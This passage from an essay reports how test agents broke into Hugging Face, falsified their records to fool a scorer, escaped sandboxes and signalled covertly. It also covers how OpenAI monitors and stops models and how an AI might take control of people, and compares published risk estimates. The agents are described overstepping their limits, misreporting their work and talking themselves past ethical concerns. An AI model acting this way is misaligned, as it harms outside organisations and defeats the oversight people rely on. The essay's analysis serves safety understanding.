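Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on others' work. Some agents described their help as altruistic. OpenAI had trained the research model to work in teams, so this need not mean the agents felt anything for one another. Whatever the motive, the help let the group keep working on a problem after individual agents had stopped.

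### They knew it was out of bounds

The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face had nothing to do with this. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent worked out that another was probably using a Hugging Face account for malicious activity and refused to take any part. OpenAI found others that left after reading the messages, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

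When agents had scruples, they more often changed a detail of what they were doing than stopped. One agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, but the break-in continued.

A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Agents instead posted their questions on the message board and often treated the replies as authoritative. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if someone with authority had approved.

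Some agents falsified the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 records, or about 7%, all of them small and fairly obvious tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. But the investigators were reading the same records, so the technique could have misled them too, and they could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

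### Which faults caused it

All three kinds of defect from the waterworks example played a part. The impossible tasks were an ordinary mistake in building the test. Before July, none of OpenAI's models had found the right answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one outside it.

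ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If so, models must also have obtained some of their earlier correct answers in other ways.

The attack also involved ordinary security faults. The package service had flaws that let agents reach the internet, and OpenAI had monitors for models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

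Training had also rewarded the wrong behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In another exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

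The messages between agents look more like goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to agents they should never have contacted. Persistence probably carried over in a similar way. It is useful when a hard task has a solution, but on an impossible task it led agents to try increasingly drastic methods. The messages do not fit this category entirely, because training sometimes rewarded unauthorised ones too.

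### What kind of intent the agents had

There is no good evidence of malice. Agents did not try to damage Hugging Face for the sake of doing damage, and some took care to avoid it. Neither account describes an agent that aimed to control people. The closest case was a coordinator that gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, but it directed other agents.

The agents had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted. They were trying to pass the test, and they treated its rules, OpenAI's barriers and Hugging Face's security as obstacles. This resembles the reward-seeking that researchers had found in o3, though the agents misjudged what the scorer rewarded. They also behaved partly as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. Two thirds of the recruits wanted computers or credentials that might be useful, and some sought new abilities for the group without knowing how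 they would use them.

The agents were willing to end their own runs, which fits less well with a drive to survive, though Bostrom had made an exception for AIs that can copy themselves. An agent that expects others to continue its work can end its own run and still serve the goal.

It is less clear whether the agents were also playing a character. They called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and one asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. They may have picked up this way of talking from stories about hackers or rebellious machines. But playing a role would not by itself explain why so much of their work was about one detail of a scoring program.

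### Was it halfway to a takeover?

Cotra was alarmed by what she found. Six months earlier, researchers had documented cheating in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. She felt that this attack was more than 50% of the way from that cheating to a full takeover that would start with agents taking over the AI company. She was judging how the agents behaved, not estimating the odds of a takeover.

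Cotra's reasons were the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to cover their tracks. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. Those copies could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. She acknowledged that the July agents had not tried very hard to be stealthy, but thought they easily could have if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer.

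Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also found the episode extraordinary. He thought readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose".

Others see a more familiar failure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, called it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. According to Veiga, some observers stressed that people had disabled guardrails. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", but also an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their work.

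OpenAI has some evidence that the setting mattered. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. Break-ins could become less likely by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If a few paragraphs of instructions can make that much difference, the agents probably weren't firmly set on breaking into systems.

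But the missing safeguards explain the failure to stop the agents better than they explain the attack itself. A filter can block a dangerous command without removing the goal behind it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the research model was not a version built to obey any request or to display dangerous tendencies. LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is also hard to defend, because the agents knowingly broke the rule about which weakness to use.

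I think the sceptics are right about the motive, but that it is less comforting than they suggest, because an agent whose only goal is to pass a test can still attack an unrelated company. The July agents seem to have lacked a goal beyond the test, so they had little reason to keep control of anything once it stopped being useful.

Cotra's fear does not depend entirely on such a goal, though. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. No single agent had to plan for the long term, because the access outlasted the agents that first gained it.

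### What the investigators could not see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and let them quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning word for word. The investigators said the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

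The period was a more serious limit. OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records were from the last week. This left out the agents' behaviour in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself, the part of the story most relevant to Cotra's fear. The investigators' task also did not include asking whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In September Willison (2026) drew attention to a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May.

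The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than the finding that they attacked.

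### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Claude therefore didn't need to break out of the test environment to reach real systems, and at first it took them for part of the exercise.

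Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in four runs and carried on each time. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company had no connection with the test, and stopped.

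Anthropic said in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company later published an assessment that added a fourth incident and contradicted its July statement. Mythos 5's reasoning had already given grounds to doubt that statement. The model's false belief was a weak excuse because it had first held the correct belief and then argued itself out of it.

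According to a letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company during a hacking test after a mistake by Irregular left internet access open. Meta disclosed the case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts such configuration errors with OpenAI's case, in which agents used an unknown flaw to reach the internet.

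Because the cases come from three companies, it is hard to blame one unusual model. But every agent was in a test that told it to break into something, so the cases are weaker evidence about how agents behave when given ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The simplest experiment would be to put similar models in a sealed copy of the test, give them impossible tasks, and tell some of them that the scorer requires only the flag. If those agents submitted the flag and stopped, that would support the view that they were only trying to finish the task. If they went on collecting credentials and access, Cotra's reading would look much stronger.

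Researchers could also reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, as OpenAI says it now does. If that ends the break-ins even in long tests with the safeguards off, the July attack will look like a fault that training can correct. It would be a bad sign if agents reported the broken task and then carried on in secret.

An outside investigator may be able to tell from the records of 13 to 19 July whether the agents that took over OpenAI's research computers were still working on their test scores or had begun to protect their access for later use. The investigator could also check who or what the agents tried to deceive. In the records that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents nearly always tried to deceive a scoring program. Agents that falsified records to keep people from shutting them down would be much closer to the kind of takeover Cotra described.

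## Could such a system succeed, and how likely is it?

An AI system that wanted to control humans would still have to gain and keep that control. People own the data centres and power stations it would depend on, and within days Hugging Face had locked out the agents that attacked it. But people have very little experience of staying in charge of anything cleverer than they are. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) reports that an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, for cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He could name only a baby controlling its mother, which works because the mother cares about the baby.

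The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the transcript of three lectures he gave in Toronto that November, he counts an event as a takeover only if AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth. In that situation, a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

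Researchers discuss four main ways an AI could gain control of humans. It might persuade people, break into computers, take over the company that builds its successors, or be given control by people who no longer want to do the work.

### How capable current systems are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working on their own. It came out in February, before the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer. People regained control each time, so those incidents don't refute the report, but agents can now do considerably more than when the experts wrote it.

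METR tracks AI capability by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and another year at that pace would multiply them by ten, to about seven weeks of full-time work.

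Finishing a task half the time is not good enough for a plan that takes months and may allow only one attempt. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 27 hours, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time, and is equally likely to fail in any hour. Its chance of completing a 270-hour plan would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If 1,200 such agents tried separately, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹²⁰⁰, or 69%. But if people had even a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that all 1,200 would go unnoticed is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million.

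Real agents don't act separately. In July they pooled their discoveries on a message board. Pooling improves their odds of success, but it also means that anyone who finds the board finds the whole group. Even so, an AI that needs many attempts is in a weak position as long as people are watching and respond to alarms.

Current models are also worse at work whose results are hard to check, which is the kind a takeover would need most. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to train a model to decide whom to trust or when to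 act openly, because nobody can run large numbers of trial takeovers and score the results.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured in tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours, far below 27. But the share was only 23% in March. Christiano cites a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and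 now do around 40%.

The measures give different levels of ability, but all of them are rising. A system that people could easily defeat today may be harder to defeat in a year, though Naam's figures suggest a slower change than METR's.

### Persuading people

In the film *Ex Machina*, the AI Ava escapes her cell by persuading one man to change the locks. Experiments with real chatbots have mostly tested how well they persuade large numbers of voters rather than one person in a position to help them.

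In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the following year, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Political advertisements usually have a much smaller effect.

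*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of trials on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

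A ten-point shift could decide an election, but changing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from handing over a password. The voters had agreed to take part, nobody argued the other side, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. Outside an experiment, people talk to their friends and can ask a rival chatbot. Banks and armies also require more than one person to approve their most dangerous actions, so winning over a single insider may not be enough.

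However, an AI might need to persuade only one administrator with the right access, not a whole electorate. Trials lasting a few minutes are weak evidence of how well that person would resist persuasion after months of daily conversation. An AI could also use persuasion simply to delay a decision. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems could disrupt people's attempts to agree on a shutdown. Keeping a committee arguing for a week is easier than making it obey, and would work just as well for an AI that needed only a week.

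### Breaking into computers

The evidence that AI agents can break into computers is much stronger, because they have already broken into several companies. OpenAI's later models are probably better at it than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's safety rules define this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that month and put its largest planned training run on hold.

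Another escape followed in September, when a model in training reached another company's chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

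OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. After the July attack, it had already cut most of the connections between its training computers and the internet, keeping a few for jobs such as logging and checking identities. It then had its own agents attack the remaining connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, which gave them some form of internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and found a way to signal to one another by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

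OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed training without a live internet connection. Agents that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company learned from the July attack not to rely on isolation alone, so it now also monitors most uses of its leading models and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff or customers.

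The company has also built a system called Control Room for stopping models in an emergency. Before a model produces more output, the software running it must check that its job still has permission to run. Once staff order a job to stop, it can continue for at most 35 seconds. This works without the model's cooperation, which partly addresses Omohundro's worry about a machine that resists being switched off.

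The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September, most of the delay came earlier, while people worked out what to do. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem. For likely violations of critical security limits, it expects staff to pause the job if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everything works as planned, an agent could therefore have about an hour to act, which is much less than the days it took to stop the July attack but still enough for a fast agent to do a lot.

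Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own systems. If an agent copied a model's weights to computers elsewhere, the copy could act without Control Room's permission. OpenAI therefore has to keep such a copy from leaving its systems, and isolation and monitoring matter more for that than the brake does.

Breaking into a computer does not by itself give an AI control over what the computer's owner does. A company can disconnect its network, restore its records and change its passwords. It can also use AI for defence, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. This should help if the defending models are reliable. But if the defender and the attacker are copies of the same model, or learned from the same faulty reward, they may share the fault that caused the attack.

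### Why not pull the plug?

Whether an AI could take control of humans, and how likely that is, depends on how much it still needs people.

At present, an AI needs humans for almost everything. A leading model is only a very large file until somebody runs it on specialised chips, which few factories make. The chips need electricity and cooling, and people repair the equipment when it breaks. An AI that attacked the people who supply it would soon run out of replacement parts. It also could not quickly invent a way to do without them. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

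Christiano expects AI systems to become less dependent on humans, and thinks they could take over drones and other robots or design new weapons. Stuart Russell went further, suggesting to NDTV in November 2026 that machines with a better knowledge of physics might turn off the sun for a few days or remove the oxygen from the air. Nobody knows of any way to do these things. Russell's point is that we might not understand the method a superintelligence used. That is possible, but it gives us no way to estimate how likely a takeover is. It should count for little in a forecast about the next few years, and for more in one about machines vastly more intelligent than humans.

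Russell also said that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and value their own existence above that of humans. The evidence is mixed. Some models have resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, but several of the July agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs.

A more immediate problem is that people may not want to switch an AI system off. Once hospitals and banks rely on it, switching it off does harm straight away, while leaving it on may be safe. Christiano points out that a company or country that stops using AI also takes a risk if others keep using it. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that if the United States and China each believe the winner of an AI race will dominate the world, neither will readily shut down its best system because of an ambiguous warning.

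Rival AI systems could make a takeover less likely or more likely. A system with different goals might expose another system's plot, since it has nothing to gain from the plot's success. But the existence of rivals also gives people a reason to keep running a system they have doubts about.

### Taking over the company

Cotra's scenario, in which a hidden group of agents gradually takes over an AI company, avoids most of these obstacles. The agents would not have to steal chips or electricity, because the company would keep buying both. In August, Cotra expected leading agents to be able to set up such a group within about six months. She did not predict that a takeover would follow that quickly, since the group could seize hard power only once governments and armies depended on the company's models.

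AI companies are already handing over research to AI. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that percentage from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

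A company that improves its models twice as fast as an equal rival will be a year of ordinary progress ahead after twelve months. Such a lead matters for Cotra's scenario because a group that controlled one of several evenly matched companies would still face the others. Christiano now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at around two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data.

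Faster research also makes the group harder to find. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. People would then need AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, and a hidden group would try to corrupt the ones doing the checking.

One weakness of the plan is that the agents would have to make sure each new generation of models shared their aims, a problem human researchers have not solved. A company retrains its models constantly and could wipe out the group by accident, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt the package service and erased the agents' earlier messages. Some traits do pass from one generation to the next without any plan, as ChatGPT's fondness for goblins did when OpenAI reused text from its models, but the agents' plan would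 also require secrecy and coordination.

Poor judgement is a problem for the agents too. If METR's staff could not use any of the tests that models designed, similar models probably could not run a secret organisation for years without a serious mistake. Cotra's scenario is more plausible for future models, which she expects the hidden agents to recruit. The best time to stop the agents is therefore early, while their judgement is still poor and people can still follow the company's research.

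### Handing over control without a fight

Russell thinks people could also lose control slowly, without any attack. Office workers at every level might teach an AI to do their jobs, until the company dismisses them and the AI runs the business. The same could happen in governments and universities. As people do less of the thinking, they become worse at it and so depend on AI even more. Russell calls the result "cognitive enfeeblement".

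In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems seize power in a way that leaves humans disempowered.

AI systems can gain power without people losing any. Russell observes that AI is already better at mathematics than all the professors, but the professors still decide whom their universities employ and what students learn. In his slow version, by contrast, people lose power even though no system seizes it. Bales's use of "takeover" would exclude that case, but it fits the broader definition if people cannot reverse the loss.

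The obstacles to an attack hardly apply here. People pay for the chips and electricity because they want the service. There may be no plot to detect, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. Competition makes matters worse, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't.

Armed forces face the same pressure. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could leave governments less time to decide in a crisis and tempt them to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have promised not to do this. But the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that automated part of the decision, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons might build a similar one.

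Law and habit are the main obstacles to a handover of control to AI. Parliaments can require a human signature, and voters can object. The models are also limited, so employers still need people for work that calls for judgement. A handover is easier to reverse than a conquest, at least while somebody remembers how to do the work. A tax office that dismisses its inspectors in January can probably rehire them in June. After thirty years there may be nobody to rehire, though Russell gives no evidence on how quickly such skills would disappear across a whole society.

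This route requires less from the AI than the other three. It needs no bad intent or programming error, and current systems could carry out its early stages. But it would probably take decades, and people could stop it at many points if they chose to.

### What the estimates are about

Published estimates of the danger range from well below 1% to about 50%. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement, but much of it comes from people estimating different things.

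In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". This description is loose, because AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and people could survive the latter. The median was 10% for a question about humans failing to control AI, but only 5% for one about advances in AI in general. The second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because the general question covers every case of failed control. Different researchers answered the two questions, but mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

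Most of the other estimates are individual judgements. Hinton gave his in December 2024, having earlier said 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his in September 2026 after a colleague resigned in protest. That same month, Christiano gave figures for the risk over one and three years and called them personal judgements. In his November lecture, he said the three-year risk was high, but that he had no quantitative model or comparable events to derive a number from.

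Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues used a more careful method in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). In 2022 they ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, spent months exchanging arguments about the same questions. The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
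|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Failure to control AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, with no deadline | 10% (median) |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI leads to human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
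| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% |

Some sceptics reject attempts to estimate the risk. LeCun considers the danger of an unstoppable takeover overblown. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He is right that no experiment produced the figure, but an estimate close to zero would have no better basis, because nobody has observed how often civilisations survive building superintelligence.

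### Why nobody can average them

The simplest difficulty in comparing these estimates is that they are for different events. Christiano would call it a takeover if AI systems ruled a population that lived in comfort, but Hubinger's prediction would not have come true, because everyone would be alive. Hubinger's prediction would come true without a takeover if a dictator ordered an obedient AI to kill everyone. Carlsmith's estimate, which rose from about 5% to more than 10%, is for a third event, because he counted only a permanent loss of power to systems that seek it.

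Converting the figures to a common deadline requires a guess about how the risk changes over time. If it stays constant, Christiano's 15% over three years is about 5.3% a year, which comes to 42% over Hubinger's ten years. But Christiano's figure for the first year is only 4%, so he must expect close to 6% in each of the next two. After that, the danger might keep growing as models improve, or fall as people learn to control them.

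Christiano's 50% estimate applies only if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way. He does not expect them to, so 50% is not his forecast of what will happen. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that they do, and the risk is 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. Russell says that the heads of AI companies have given figures between 10% and 50%, but those apply only if the companies succeed in building superintelligence.

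The estimates are also not independent, because the people making them influence each other. Hinton has said that he used to warn people about the next ten years, and that Christiano's talk of 18 months terrifies him. The tournament and the survey took place before AI agents could do much, so their participants might well answer differently now. Any average would also leave out LeCun and Huang, because neither puts a number on his doubts here.

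Even the choice of average would make a large difference. The ordinary mean of 0.38% and 50% is about 25%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is about 4.4%. It is better to ask everyone about one event with one deadline, as the tournament did. Its experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as its superforecasters did.
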